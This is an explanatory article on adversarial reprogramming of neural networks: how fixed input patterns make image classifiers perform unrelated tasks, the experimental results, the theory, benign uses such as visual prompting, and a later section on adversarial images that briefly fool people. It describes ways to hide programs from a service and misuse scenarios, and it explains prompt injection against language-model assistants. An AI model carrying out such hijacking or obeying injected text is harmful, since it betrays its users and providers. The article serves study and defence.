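Elsayed and colleagues wanted the network to find the answer to the new task, such as which digit a picture shows. Their attacker needs labelled examples to design the program, but can then apply the same pattern to new pictures without knowing what they show. In an ordinary targeted attack, the attacker would have to know the digit already, pick the label that stands for it, and compute a new perturbation for every picture.

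They describe the attack with two conversions. The network computes f(x) for ordinary images x, and the attacker wants g(x̃) for inputs x̃ that may be of a different kind. The conversion h_f turns x̃ into an image that the network accepts, and h_g turns the network's answer into an answer to the attacker's question. The attack succeeds if

h_g( f( h_f(x̃) ) ) = g(x̃)

If the conversions could be arbitrarily complicated, reprogramming would be trivial, because h_f could solve the task itself and the network would contribute nothing. The experiments are informative because both conversions are very simple. h_f pastes the small picture into a fixed pattern, and the other conversion is a lookup table that the researchers wrote before training.

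### A program for handwritten digits

An MNIST digit is 28 by 28 pixels, and Inception v3 takes images of 299 by 299. Elsayed and colleagues put the digit in the centre and used the space around it for the program:

P = tanh(W ⊙ M)

W holds one adjustable number for each of the 268,203 values in the large image. The mask M is 0 in the central square and 1 everywhere else, and ⊙ multiplies the two position by position. The tanh function maps any number to between −1 and 1, the range these networks use for pixel values. Since tanh(0) is 0, the program is 0 in the central square, where the digit goes. The digit takes up 28 × 28 × 3 = 2,352 values, which leaves 265,851 for the attacker to adjust. The mask isn't essential, and the researchers included it only to make the pictures easier to interpret.

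If X̃ is the large image with the digit in its central square, the network's input is

X_adv = X̃ + P

For the output, they let the first ten ImageNet labels stand for the ten digits. These labels include tench, goldfish, several sharks and ostrich, and have nothing to do with numbers. Suppose that "tiger shark" stands for 3. Training then looks for the W that minimises

−log P(h_g(y_adv) | X_adv) + λ · ‖W‖²

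Here y_adv is the correct digit, and h_g is applied in reverse, mapping the digit to its ImageNet label. The first term is the usual cross-entropy loss, with "tiger shark" as the right answer for a picture of a 3. The second term is the sum of the squares of all the numbers in W, weighted by the constant λ. It discourages extreme values to reduce overfitting.

Training averages gradients over batches of pictures, as for the toaster patch, but the desired answer now depends on the digit shown. For Inception v3, training took 60,000 steps of 400 digits each, or about 400 passes through the MNIST training set. After training, the attacker only has to add the stored pattern to a new digit, submit the image and look up which digit the returned label stands for.

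### Why the network has to be nonlinear

Elsayed and colleagues point out that nobody could reprogram a linear model this way. Its score is a weighted sum of all its inputs, so it splits into a part that comes from the data x̃ and a part that comes from the program θ:

v · x = v_x̃ · x̃ + v_θ · θ

The program's contribution is the same for every picture. It can raise or lower scores, which favours one answer throughout, but it can't change the weights the model applies to the data.

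A toy case shows the difficulty. Suppose a picture has two pixels, a and b, each either 0 (dark) or 1 (bright), and the program is a single number θ. The model outputs "yes" when 2a + b + θ is above zero. With θ = −1.5, it outputs "yes" only when a is bright. An attacker wants the output to show whether b is bright instead. Pictures with b bright score 1 + θ or 3 + θ, and pictures with b dark score θ or 2 + θ. These scores alternate between the two groups, so no value of θ separates them, even if the attacker swaps the meanings of "yes" and "no".

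Now take a small nonlinear model that outputs "yes" when its score is above 0.5:

score = max(0, a − θ) + max(0, b + θ − 1)

| a | b | Linear score | Nonlinear score with θ = 0 | Nonlinear score with θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | θ | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 + θ | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 + θ | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 + θ | 1 | 1 |

The model outputs a when θ = 0 and b when θ = 1. The weights stay the same, but the program switches off the unit that responds to a and switches on the one that responds to b.

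Deep networks contain many thousands of such units. Adding a fixed pattern to the input adds a fixed amount to each weighted sum in the first layer, so a program amounts to a change in that layer's biases, the constants that a network adds to its sums. In the final version of the paper, Elsayed and colleagues note that a convolutional network applies the same filter, with the same bias, all over the picture, but a program can add a different amount at each place. This gives the attacker more freedom than changing the shared biases would. Most first-layer filters cover only a few pixels, so they lie entirely on the frame or entirely on the digit. The frame and the digit therefore have to interact mainly in deeper layers, where each unit depends on a larger area.

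The linear explanation that Goodfellow and colleagues gave for ordinary adversarial examples therefore can't account for reprogramming. Reprogramming requires nonlinearity, but the experiments are needed to show whether a particular network is flexible enough.

### Results on six networks

The table shows accuracy on test images, and its last column is for networks with random weights. Every task has ten possible answers, so random guessing would give about 10%. CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, such as aeroplanes, birds and trucks.

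| Network | Counting squares | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | MNIST, untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 99.93% | 97.5% | 69.1% | 45.4% |
| Inception v4 | 99.99% | 96.5% | 66.8% | 18.6% |
| Inception ResNet v2 | 99.94% | 97.4% | 67.2% | 11.4% |
| ResNet v2 152 | 97.63% | 95.3% | 62.1% | 10.3% |
| ResNet v2 101 | 98.43% | 96.6% | 63.0% | 17.6% |
| ResNet v2 50 | 99.66% | 95.0% | 58.6% | 93.3% |

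The counting scores are the highest, but they are the weakest evidence. Each picture was 36 by 36 pixels and contained one to ten white squares with black frames, placed at random on a grid of 16 positions. The label "tiger shark" stood for four squares and "ostrich" for ten. Only 58,650 such pictures are possible, and training a program for Inception v3 used about 20 million samples, so nearly all of the 100,000 test pictures must have appeared in training. The task may not even require counting, because each extra square changes the picture's overall brightness by the same amount.

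MNIST is a better test because the test digits are separate from the training digits. For Inception v3, accuracy was 97.8% on the training digits and 97.5% on the test digits, and the gap was just as small for the other networks. Programs that had only memorised their training examples would have done much worse on the test digits.

On CIFAR-10 the programs did much better than chance, but their results were far from good. Elsayed and colleagues compare the results to those of typical fully connected networks, an older design in which every unit takes input from all the units in the previous layer and nothing is specialised for images. This is a modest standard for networks built to recognise photographs.

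*Exploring Adversarial Reprogramming*, a blog post from July 2018, reports an independent replication of the main result using ResNet-18, a smaller network that the original study had not used. The programs reached 96.8% accuracy on MNIST with a frame around the digit, and 97.9% with a different way of combining the digit and the program.

### Does the program reuse what the network has learned?

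A natural explanation is that ImageNet training gives a network detectors for edges, curves and textures, and the program uses them to classify digits. Engineers rely on the same kind of reuse in transfer learning when they retrain part of a trained network, often only the last layer, for a new task. An attacker who can't alter the weights would get the same benefit through the input.

Elsayed and colleagues tested this by scrambling the pixels in each digit. They must have used the same rearrangement for every digit, because otherwise almost nothing would have been left to distinguish one digit from another. A scrambled digit has no strokes or curves, so an edge detector should be little use. Yet the six networks classified 96.8% to 97.2% of the scrambled digits correctly, and four of them did better than on normal digits.

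Scrambling the CIFAR-10 pictures, by contrast, lowered accuracy by 2 to 13 percentage points, to between 55.1% and 56.2% on all six networks. The true loss may be larger, because the researchers tuned the training settings separately for the scrambled pictures and picked the best ones. So the networks' ability to process images does help with photographs, but the networks also give the attacker a large supply of nonlinear units that can combine pixels in almost any arrangement.

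A supply of nonlinear units does not seem to be enough. If it were, networks with random weights should do nearly as well as trained ones, but five of the six untrained networks classified fewer than half of the digits correctly, and two were barely better than chance. The blog post reported a similar gap, with an untrained ResNet-18 scoring 44%. In an earlier version of their paper, Elsayed and colleagues took the poor results from untrained networks as a sign that programs repurpose learned features. The final version, published at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2019, no longer draws that conclusion and instead stresses the flexibility of trained weights.

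The more cautious wording is justified because the untrained ResNet v2 50 reached 93.3%, so training on ImageNet isn't strictly necessary. Trained weights may also have an advantage unrelated to features. Elsayed and colleagues suggest that random weights may be badly scaled, so that signals grow or shrink too much through the layers and the gradients become hard to use.

The comparison was also uneven. According to the paper's appendix, the programs for the trained versions of ResNet v2 152 and 101 were trained on 24 million digits each, compared with 4.8 million for the untrained versions. This difference can't explain the whole gap, because the program for the untrained Inception v4 was trained on 20 million digits and still reached only 18.6%. But it makes the exact size of the gap hard to interpret.

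### Is there no such program, or did training fail to find it?

A poor result can mean that no pattern would make the network do the task, or that a suitable pattern exists but the optimisation didn't find it. Elsayed and colleagues call the first a limit of expressivity and the second a limit of trainability. They say they can't tell which applies to the untrained networks or to CIFAR-10, and leave the question to future work.

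Their figures rule out overfitting as the main problem. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was only 60% to 73% even on the training photographs. The program for the untrained Inception v3 got 45.3% of its training digits right, about the same as on the test digits. In both cases the program failed to fit its training examples, as either explanation would predict.

Some of the shortfall on CIFAR-10 may come from the lookup table. In *Exploring Adversarial Reprogramming*, ResNet-18 reached 61.8% accuracy with ten arbitrary labels. The blogger then divided all 1,000 ImageNet labels among the ten classes according to how the network already classified the photographs, so that "airliner", for example, counted as an aeroplane. Accuracy rose to 67.6%, with less than half as much training. The blogger concedes that this is hardly an attack any more, since labelling a truck a "trailer truck" is the network's original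 job. But the result shows that the accuracy reached with one arbitrary table isn't the highest a network can achieve.

Englert and Lazic (2022) proved in *Adversarial Reprogramming Revisited* that certain untrained two-layer networks with random weights can be reprogrammed to arbitrarily high accuracy on simple artificial data. Random weights therefore don't necessarily prevent reprogramming, although the proof doesn't cover networks as deep as Inception v4.

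### Adversarial training gives no protection

Elsayed and colleagues also reprogrammed an adversarially trained version of Inception v3. It classified 97.52% of the 10,000 test digits correctly, compared with 97.53% for the ordinary version. Adversarial training therefore didn't prevent reprogramming, but it may have made it harder, because the program for this version was trained with 30 million digits instead of 24 million.

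"Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks" offers three reasons why adversarial training did little to stop reprogramming. The attacker wants a new function rather than a particular mistake, a program can be much larger than the perturbations used in the training, and a defence learned on ImageNet photographs may not carry over to other data. The size of the program is probably enough to explain the result, since the frame around a digit can use the full range from black to white and contains no photograph that must stay recognisable. A more demanding test would use a program as faint as an ordinary perturbation against the defended network, but the paper reports tests of faint programs only on the undefended network.

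### Small, faint and hidden programs

A digit in the middle of a large coloured pattern is easy to spot, so Elsayed and colleagues tried to make the attack less conspicuous in the final version of the paper, again with MNIST and Inception v3.

They first shrank the program. Accuracy was 96% when it covered 55% of the image's pixels, 95% when it covered 24%, and 83% when it covered only 5%. Even the smallest program had roughly 13,000 adjustable values, so this doesn't show that a few pixels would be enough.

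They then limited how far the program could change any pixel to 10%, 6% or 3% of the range of possible values. Under the strictest limit, a pixel could change by at most 8 on the 0 to 255 scale, which made the program nearly invisible.

In the last experiment they hid the digit as well. They scattered its pixels over the image in a fixed order, weakened both the digit and the program, and added the result to an ordinary ImageNet photograph:

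P_X = α · tanh( shuffle(X̃) + W ⊙ shuffle(M) )

X_adv = clip( X_ImageNet + P_X )

The constant α sets the maximum change, and the clip function keeps the pixel values within the valid range. The mask has to be shuffled in the same way as the digit's pixels so that the program doesn't overlap them. The result looks like a normal photograph to a person, but the network's label for it gives the digit. Accuracy ranged from 77% to 96% across the faint and hidden programs, so concealment lowers accuracy but doesn't defeat the attack.

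The disguise would fool a person looking at one image more easily than a service that keeps records. The researchers used the same photograph to hide every digit, so a service could easily notice a customer who submitted thousands of almost identical pictures and got ten different labels for them. The researchers suggest that an attacker could hide the data in more complex ways and choose the photograph more carefully.

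### The misuse that the researchers expected

The most direct danger Elsayed and colleagues describe is theft of computing power. In their example, an online photo service uses a classifier to label its customers' pictures. To solve captchas, the puzzles that websites use to block automated sign-ups, a spammer embeds them in an adversarial program and uploads the resulting images. The service's labels reveal the solutions, which the spammer uses to open accounts.

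Elsayed and colleagues see a greater danger in the possibility that someone could make a system do work its provider forbids. The provider would see only requests to label pictures and answers such as "goldfish", and might never learn what the answers meant. In an earlier version of their paper, they also mentioned mining cryptocurrency and imagined an image or a sound that reprograms a phone's digital assistant, which has access to its owner's email and credit cards. The final version omits cryptocurrency and only briefly mentions turning assistants into spies or spam bots.

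The more ambitious scenarios depend on recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step and carry information forward in a memory. Some of these networks can in principle perform any computation. Elsayed and colleagues reason that an attacker would need inputs for only a few basic operations, such as raising a counter, lowering it, and moving to another part of the input when the counter reaches zero, and could combine them to build any program. They didn't test this idea, and their experiments cover only image classifiers. The method also doesn't apply directly to text, because one can't add a small number to a word. *Adversarial Reprogramming of Text Classification Neural Networks* (2018) proposed a different conversion for text.

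Stealing computing power from the networks the researchers attacked makes little economic sense. To get a 784-pixel digit classified, the attacker has to send an image of 268,203 values, about 340 times as much data. Designing the program takes tens of millions of forward and backward passes through the network and requires access to its weights. An attacker with the weights and that much computing power could classify the digits on their own computers.

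Having a copy of a similar network does not seem to be enough to reprogram a classifier either. *Exploring Adversarial Reprogramming* applied a program made for ResNet-18 to AlexNet, ResNet-34 and ResNet-50, which labelled almost every digit a "jigsaw puzzle". ResNet-18 gave the same label to a phone photograph of a reprogrammed 5. This was only one photograph, and nobody had optimised the program to withstand a camera, so the result is weak evidence of what a better-prepared attacker could do.

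### Parasitic computing and weird machines

Elsayed and colleagues relate the attack to earlier ways of making computers do work their owners never intended. In 2001, physicists and computer scientists demonstrated parasitic computing, in which one computer uses ordinary internet messages to make others solve a problem for it. Each message carries a checksum, a number that the receiving computer uses to detect transmission errors. The researchers put a possible solution to a logic puzzle into each message and chose the checksum so that it would match only if the solution was correct. Web servers discarded the messages with wrong solutions as damaged and replied to the rest. The servers thus checked the solutions without their owners' knowledge and without anyone breaking into them.

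Reprogramming works like parasitic computing, in that the attacker sends a valid input and reads the result from a routine reply. It also has a similar weakness. In parasitic computing, the effort of communicating with the servers outweighed the benefit of sharing out the work, according to The Kurzweil Library's *Parasite corrals computer power*.

The other comparison is with "weird machines", a term from computer security. In *Exploit Programming*, Bratus, Locasto and colleagues (2011) explain how attackers use carefully built inputs to make a program perform computations that its designers thought impossible. For example, if a program copies an overlong input into memory without checking its length, the excess can overwrite the address of the code that runs next. The attacker can then string together pieces of code that the program already contains. In effect, these pieces are the instructions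 of an unintended machine, and the input is a program for it. Bratus and colleagues regard a working attack as a constructive proof that the machine exists.

An adversarial program shows that a network built to recognise animals and household objects can also be made to read digits, using only the computing machinery already in the network. But it gives the attacker far less than a conventional exploit does. As Elsayed and colleagues note, it works only within the neural network and gives no access to the computer that runs it. An image classifier also makes just one pass from input to output, so each image gives the attacker a single calculation of fixed length. If the service returns only the top label out of 1,000, the attacker receives about ten bits of information per image.

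## Why does reprogramming work, and what has it been used for?

Reprogramming works when a network has enough varied nonlinear units that a fixed input pattern can switch off only the unhelpful ones. Training on many varied photographs tends to produce such units, but random weights can provide them too. Since 2018, researchers have mostly used the method to adapt existing models to new tasks, and there is little sign of the theft of computing power that Elsayed and colleagues warned about.

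### A program for a random network

In the 2018 experiments, five of six untrained networks read fewer than half of the digits correctly. Either no suitable program existed for them, or training had failed to find one. Englert and Lazic proved that for a simpler kind of network with random weights, a suitable program does exist. Their network has d inputs and a single hidden layer of k units:

N(x) = Σⱼ aⱼ · max(0, wⱼ · x)

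The ReLU function, max(0, u), leaves positive sums unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The entries of each wⱼ are random draws from a normal distribution with variance 1/d, and each aⱼ is 1/√k or −1/√k with equal probability. The network's answer is the sign of N(x).

The new task is to tell two noisy patterns apart. One pattern, φ, is a list of positive and negative values of equal magnitude, and the other is −φ. Each example starts as one of the two, and then each value changes sign with probability ½ − τ, so a smaller τ makes the task harder.

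A unit is helpful if aⱼ(wⱼ · φ) is positive, because it then responds more strongly to the pattern for which it pushes the output the right way. About half the units in a random network are unhelpful, and the two groups largely cancel out. The attacker therefore looks for a program p that satisfies

wⱼ · p = 0 for every helpful unit

wⱼ · p = −√(d/u) for every unhelpful unit

where u is the number of unhelpful units. This gives k equations in d unknowns. If the width k is no greater than the input dimension d, the random vectors wⱼ are linearly independent with probability 1, and a solution exists. Suppose the network has 100 units, 50 of them unhelpful, and 5,000 inputs that are each 1 or −1. The program lowers every unhelpful sum by 10, but without the program these sums rarely go beyond 3 in either direction. The unhelpful units therefore output zero, and the helpful ones decide the answer.

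The theorem covers tasks that get harder as d grows, within limits. If k grows like d to the power κ, the difficulty 1/τ must grow more slowly than d to the power κ/2, and the length of the data vectors more slowly than d to the power 1 − κ/2. The expected accuracy then approaches 100% as d grows. The proof shows that a program exists by solving equations for it, whereas attackers use gradient search to find programs for deep networks.

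### What went wrong in 2018

Englert and Lazic also found a likely practical cause of the 2018 failures. Many deep image networks contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale signals using averages recorded during training. An untrained network has no recorded averages, so with the usual software settings these layers have no effect. They passed 50 images of random noise through each untrained network to give the layers sensible averages, and then froze the whole network. They enlarged each digit to full size and blended it into the program at a weight of about 5%.

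Four of their six networks had also been in the 2018 study. The table shows accuracy on MNIST with random weights.

| Untrained network | Elsayed and colleagues | Englert and Lazic |
|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 45.4% | 90.2% |
| ResNet v2 50 | 93.3% | 88.8% |
| ResNet v2 101 | 17.6% | 90.9% |
| ResNet v2 152 | 10.3% | 72.0% |

Badly scaled signals, which Elsayed and colleagues had suspected, therefore probably explain much of the original gap. The comparison is imperfect, because the two teams also combined the digits with the program differently, and Englert and Lazic got less reliable results when they put the digit in the middle of a frame. Trained networks still do better, at 95% or more. These experiments also don't show that random weights would be enough for colour photographs such as those in CIFAR-10.

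### When training gets in the way

Zheng, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Why Adversarial Reprogramming Works, When It Fails*, began with what looked like an easy case. They took a small network that recognised handwritten Chinese digits and tried to make it read the Arabic digits of MNIST. To their surprise, it got only 19.1% right. They went on to test 14 combinations of network, original task and new task. The results for AlexNet, an older image network, show the pattern:

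| AlexNet trained on | New task | Accuracy | Gradient alignment before | Gradient alignment after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Chinese digits | 97.2% | 19.3% | 19.4% |
| ImageNet | MNIST | 90.1% | 29.0% | 18.8% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 46.0% | 13.6% | 11.3% |
| MNIST | Chinese digits | 49.1% | 14.5% | 9.1% |
| Chinese digits | MNIST | 21.8% | 92.1% | 5.3% |
| Nothing | MNIST | 20.5% | 5.0% | 6.0% |

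The last two columns relate to Zheng and colleagues' explanation. Each training example i has a gradient gᵢ, which shows how its loss would respond to changes in the program. For a small change δ, the average loss changes by about δ · g, where g is the average of all the gradients. If each value of δ can lie between −1 and 1, the best choice is −sign(g), which is the fast method applied to all the examples at once. It lowers the loss by ‖g‖₁, the sum of the magnitudes in g. When examples call for opposite changes, their gradients cancel and a single pattern can do little. Zheng and colleagues measure this as

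r = ‖g‖₁ / ( (1/n) Σᵢ ‖gᵢ‖₁ )

For two examples with gradients (3, −1) and (1, −3), the average is (2, −2) and r is 1. For (3, −1) and (−3, 1), the average is (0, 0) and r is 0.

Across the 14 tasks, accuracy had a correlation of 0.98 with the alignment measured after the program was complete. But it had no significant correlation with the alignment beforehand, which was above 90% in the two cases where networks trained on Chinese digits failed on MNIST. Englert and Lazic objected that the correlation with the final alignment is unsurprising and that it is unclear how anyone could use it to predict success. The linear approximation can also describe only a small step of the search, because a finished program uses the full range of pixel values and depends on switching units on and off, which a linear model can't do.

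Zheng and colleagues concluded that reprogramming works best when the network has learned a complex function and the new task is simple. Similarity between the two tasks didn't help. A network trained only to distinguish ten digits may have learned a function too simple to be useful for any other task.

Englert and Lazic proved an extreme version of this for a two-layer network trained indefinitely on two classes that are easy to separate. In the limit, each unit either points in one of two directions or has negligible weight, so an attacker designing a program has almost nothing to choose between. If the attacker fixes the meaning of the two labels in advance, then for about half of all possible patterns φ, no program does much better than guessing when d is large. The theorem doesn't cover an attacker who sees the task first and swaps the labels. Englert and Lazic also didn't test whether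 long training has this effect on real image networks.

In *Model Reprogramming Demystified*, Chung, Fan and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation for why better source models usually reprogram better. They treat networks as extremely wide, which makes training mathematically tractable. They use a matrix that records how much a training step on one example changes the network's output for another. If the matrix's smallest eigenvalue is close to zero, some differences between examples are hard to learn by adjusting the program. Under further assumptions, this eigenvalue rises and falls with the smallest eigenvalue of the source model's corresponding matrix.

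### From attack to training method

Like attackers, many legitimate users want to adapt a model without changing its weights. A hospital may have too few scans to train a large network, and a company may sell access to a model but keep the weights secret. Researchers soon reprogrammed text classifiers, and others reprogrammed image networks to classify DNA sequences and the sentiment of sentences.

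Tsai, Chen and Ho (2020), in *Transfer Learning without Knowing*, removed the need for access to the weights. Their method sends the model an image with the current program, and then sends it again with the program shifted slightly in a random direction U. If f is the loss, W the program's adjustable values, d their number and β the size of the shift, one estimate of the gradient is

d · [ f(W + βU) − f(W) ] / β · U

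The method averages this over a few dozen random directions and then takes an ordinary training step. Tsai and colleagues also assigned several ImageNet labels to each new class and averaged their probabilities.

They tested the method on three medical tasks: detecting autism from brain scans of 1,034 people, grading eye damage from diabetes, and classifying skin lesions. Each person's brain scan was summarised as a 200 by 200 grid of correlations between brain regions. The table gives test accuracy for ResNet-50. Fine-tuning means continuing to train the network's own weights on the new data.

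| Task | Trained from scratch | Fine-tuned | Reprogrammed, black-box | Reprogrammed, white-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autism (2 classes) | 51.6% | 52.9% | 70.3% | 73.0% |
| Diabetic eye damage (5 classes) | 73.4% | 76.6% | 79.3% | 80.5% |
| Skin lesions (7 classes) | 72.1% | 76.9% | 81.7% | 82.1% |

The 17-point lead on autism is less impressive than it looks because the baseline was weak. The fine-tuned network was barely better than always answering "no autism", which would be right for 51.4% of the people. A specialised method from the earlier literature reached 69.4%, and with about a thousand people, reprogramming's one-point difference from that score could easily be chance. The more robust result is that the black-box version came within three points of the white-box version on all three tasks.

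*Voice2Series*, a 2021 method, reprograms a network that recognises spoken commands to classify other time series, for which labelled data are often scarce. According to the survey *Model Reprogramming* (2022), it matched or beat the best published results on 19 of 30 datasets.

For photographs, the method became known as visual prompting. In *Exploring Visual Prompts for Adapting Large-Scale Models* (2022), Bahng, Jahanian and colleagues trained a border 30 pixels wide and added it to every picture in a dataset. They used CLIP, where captions can name the new classes, so no arbitrary lookup table is needed. Averaged over 12 datasets, CLIP's accuracy was 54.2% with captions alone and 78.2% with the border added. Training a single new layer on CLIP's internal features gave 83.1%, and fine-tuning the whole model gave 86.9%.

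A dataset of house numbers inflates the average gain from the border, because CLIP with captions alone scored 5.1% on it, worse than guessing among ten digits. Without that dataset, the border still adds about 19 points on average. On ordinary image classifiers with an arbitrary lookup table, visual prompting scored more than 40 points below training a new layer. Bahng and colleagues also suggested a beneficial use for adversarial patches, in which pedestrians could wear a pattern that makes them easier for cars to detect.

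### How much does the input pattern contribute?

Much of that gap may come from how researchers read the outputs. In *You Only Reprogram Once*, Li, Ansari and colleagues (2026) left the input pattern untrained and used all 1,000 of ResNet-18's output scores. In one pass through the training data, they calculated the average scores for each new class and how the scores vary together within classes, then derived a linear rule from these statistics. The method averaged 69.1% accuracy across 12 datasets, compared with 60.8% for an earlier method that trained a pattern and a linear rule together for 200 passes.

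The input pattern still mattered for some tasks. On the house numbers, Li and colleagues' rule reached only 60.6% accuracy, and training the pattern for 20 more passes raised this to 84.7%. On German traffic signs, accuracy rose from 75.9% to 84.5%. Both sets of pictures differ more than most of the others from the photographs the network was trained on, so the pattern probably also mattered for the digits in the 2018 experiments. For everyday photographs, much of the useful information is already in the network's outputs.

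Ye, Chen and Liu (2026), in *On the Learnability of Model Reprogramming*, separate these two sources of error exactly. If the network gives the same label to inputs from different new classes, no lookup table can tell them apart. Even if the labels differ between classes, the result can still be poor because the table isn't flexible enough. In one experiment, a network that recognised upright digits was used to classify digits turned by 90 degrees as odd or even. With a free choice of rotation and lookup table, the error was about 1%. It was about 40% when the researchers couldn't rotate the pictures, and 36% when they could rotate them but the table could only split the digits at one point in their numerical order.

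Untrained networks stayed close to chance under the same procedure. This need not contradict Englert and Lazic, because the procedure allowed only four rotations of the input, and an optimised pattern with thousands of adjustable values gives an attacker far more freedom.

### What programs share with prompts

Prompt tuning is the closest equivalent for language models. Engineers train a short series of numerical vectors and place it in front of the vectors that represent the user's words. As in reprogramming, the model's weights stay fixed, backpropagation runs through the model to the input, and the same learned pattern is used for every example. A language model usually needs no lookup table, because it can write the answer in words.

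Ye, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Reprogrammability*, put both methods into one formula, along with ordinary written prompts:

f′(x) = O( f( I(x, c) ) )

Here f is the fixed model and x is the new input. The functions I and O correspond to the two conversions that Elsayed and colleagues described, but I also takes a context c, such as instructions or worked examples. In prompt tuning, I adds learned vectors. With a written prompt, I puts the instructions next to the input, which requires no training.

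The formula shows a practical advantage of reprogramming, which is that the number of values to learn depends on the size of the input and the task and need not grow with the size of the model. The formula is weaker as an explanation, because it fits almost any use of a fixed model and doesn't predict which tasks will work. The studies of random networks, gradients and lookup tables were attempts to predict this.

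### Did the predicted misuse arrive?

Elsayed and colleagues imagined spammers using a photo service to solve captchas. Zheng and colleagues in 2021 and Englert and Lazic in 2022 still described such misuse as a possibility, citing only the original paper, and no documented case seems to have appeared since. Someone may have tried it unnoticed, because a well-hidden program would be hard to detect.

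Tsai and colleagues showed that the attack can work on a commercial service. They reprogrammed Clarifai's content moderation system, which labels pictures as safe or as containing nudity, drugs or gore, to detect autism from the brain scan data. Designing the program took 23,800 queries and cost $23.04, and the resulting classifier was 67.3% accurate. But the researchers paid the normal price for their queries, so they weren't stealing computing power, and a freely available model could often do better than a classifier this inaccurate.

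The phone assistant turned against its owner is the 2018 scenario that has come closest to reality, though through a different method, prompt injection. In prompt injection, a third party places text where a language model will read it, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows that text instead of doing what its user asked. As in reprogramming, the aim is to make a fixed model do the attacker's task by changing only its input.

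An image classifier isn't trained to follow instructions, so an attacker needs gradients or thousands of queries to find a pattern that works. Developers do train language models to follow instructions, so ordinary sentences can be enough, as with misleading text in a physical scene. The attacker also doesn't need to send the input or see the output, and the victim is the assistant's user rather than the service's provider.

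In the formula above, prompt injection means that part of x, the material to be processed, acts as c, the instructions. A language model receives both as text, and the formula doesn't record who wrote which part. A photo service could reject adversarial programs without inconveniencing its customers, who rarely upload digits framed by coloured noise. But an assistant can't reject everything that looks like an instruction, because its user's requests look the same. Its developers have to make it follow instructions from the people it should obey and treat other text only as material to read.

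## Do the same adversarial images mislead people who see them briefly?

Adversarial images also mislead people who see them briefly, but only slightly. When people saw a picture for about a fifteenth of a second, changes designed to fool neural networks raised the people's error rate by several percentage points. The same changes fooled networks that hadn't been used to design them most of the time.

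Human vision is an extreme black-box target because nobody can compute a gradient through a brain, and no volunteer will answer the tens of thousands of queries that some black-box attacks need. An attack must therefore rely on adversarial examples transferring from neural networks to people. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Human and Computer Vision* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) tested whether they do. Three of the seven researchers also wrote the reprogramming paper.

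Most researchers assumed adversarial images had no effect on people, although nobody had tested this thoroughly. Elsayed and colleagues thought either result would be useful. If the brain resists these attacks, it has some mechanism for doing so that engineers can try to copy. If it doesn't, engineers might do better to build systems that stay secure even when one component makes mistakes.

Attacks that have to work from many angles or on many models sometimes look like their target, as the toaster patch does, which was already a hint that they could transfer to people. Elsayed and colleagues saw this resemblance when they altered a photograph of a cat to make networks answer "dog". When they used one network to make the attack, two other networks still answered "cat". With five, one of the two switched to "dog", and with ten, both did. The picture also looked more like a dog to people as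 the number of networks grew. But the researchers warned that the image might be either closer to fooling people or closer to being a genuine picture of a dog.

### Bringing the networks closer to the eye

Elsayed and colleagues used an ensemble attack on ten ImageNet networks. These networks used the same six designs that appear in the reprogramming study. The attack was a targeted version of the basic iterative method, with steps of 2 units, and it minimised

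J = −log P_ens(y_target | X)

P_ens(y | X) ∝ exp( (1/10) Σₖ log Pₖ(y | X) )

where Pₖ is the probability that network k gives to class y. For "dog", this is the sum of the probabilities of all the dog breeds. P_ens is a geometric mean, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1, and it gives a lot of weight to any network that strongly disagrees. Suppose nine networks give "dog" a probability of 0.9 and the tenth gives it one in a million. The ordinary average is 0.81, but P_ens is only 0.64, so the attack gains more from winning over the tenth network. For the main test, the researchers kept only images that fooled all ten.

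They also put a layer in front of each network that blurs the picture roughly as the eye does. People see sharply only in about the central 5 degrees of their visual field, and a network sees every pixel equally well. For a point at distance r from the centre of the picture, and a viewer at distance d from the screen, the angle from the centre of gaze is

θ = arctan(r/d)

The picture was 15.24 cm wide and the viewer sat 61 cm away, so its left and right edges were about 7 degrees from the centre. The layer blurred each part of the picture according to its angle from the centre, using measurements from macaque monkeys. Backpropagation ran through the blur, so the attack gained nothing from fine detail near the edges that a viewer couldn't see.

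This layer may not have been necessary. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, largely the same team, did not detect a reliably strong benefit from it in their 2023 follow-up, *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*.

The last adjustment was to show the images only briefly. With time to look, people tell cats from dogs almost perfectly, so a weak influence on their perception would not change their answers. When the display is very short, they make mistakes even on normal pictures, and a small influence can show up as more errors. A short display also limits how much the brain can use its feedback connections, which far outnumber the connections running forward from the eye. All ten networks process a picture in a single forward pass, so a brief glimpse should make human vision more like theirs.

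### What the viewers did

The 38 participants had normal or corrected vision. According to Veerabadran and colleagues, they came from the researchers' institute but did not work on any of the team's projects. Each session used one pair of classes: cat and dog, spider and snake, or broccoli and cabbage. The team chose these broad classes because few people could identify ImageNet's narrower ones, such as the Chesapeake Bay retriever.

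Each trial went as follows:

1. A cross appeared in the middle of the screen for half a second to a second, and the participant looked at it.
2. A picture replaced it for 63 milliseconds, or 71 in some sessions.
3. Ten random high-contrast patterns, called masks, followed for 20 milliseconds each. They disrupt the processing that would otherwise continue after a picture disappears.
4. The participant pressed one of two buttons, with up to 2.2 or 2.5 seconds to answer after the last mask.

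"Time-limited" refers mainly to how long people saw the picture, since they had much longer to answer. Each person completed between 140 and 950 trials.

The team removed pictures that people could have classified by colour or brightness alone. In the cat and dog sessions, for example, they excluded photographs with large green lawns, because nearly all of these showed dogs.

One conference reviewer of the paper by Elsayed and colleagues asked whether people might have pressed the wrong button, since the researchers randomly reassigned the buttons between sessions. The published version mentions labels beside the buttons and practice trials with feedback. Such mistakes should also be equally common for every kind of picture, so they can't explain a difference between kinds.

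### Four kinds of picture

The published paper by Elsayed and colleagues names the four conditions *image*, *adv*, *flip* and *false*.

| Condition | Picture shown | ε | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | An unaltered photograph from one of the two classes | – | Gives the normal error rate for a brief display |
| Adv | The photograph with a perturbation towards the other class | 32 | Tests the attack |
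| Flip | The photograph with the same perturbation turned upside down | 32 | Tests whether any similar noise would do as much harm |
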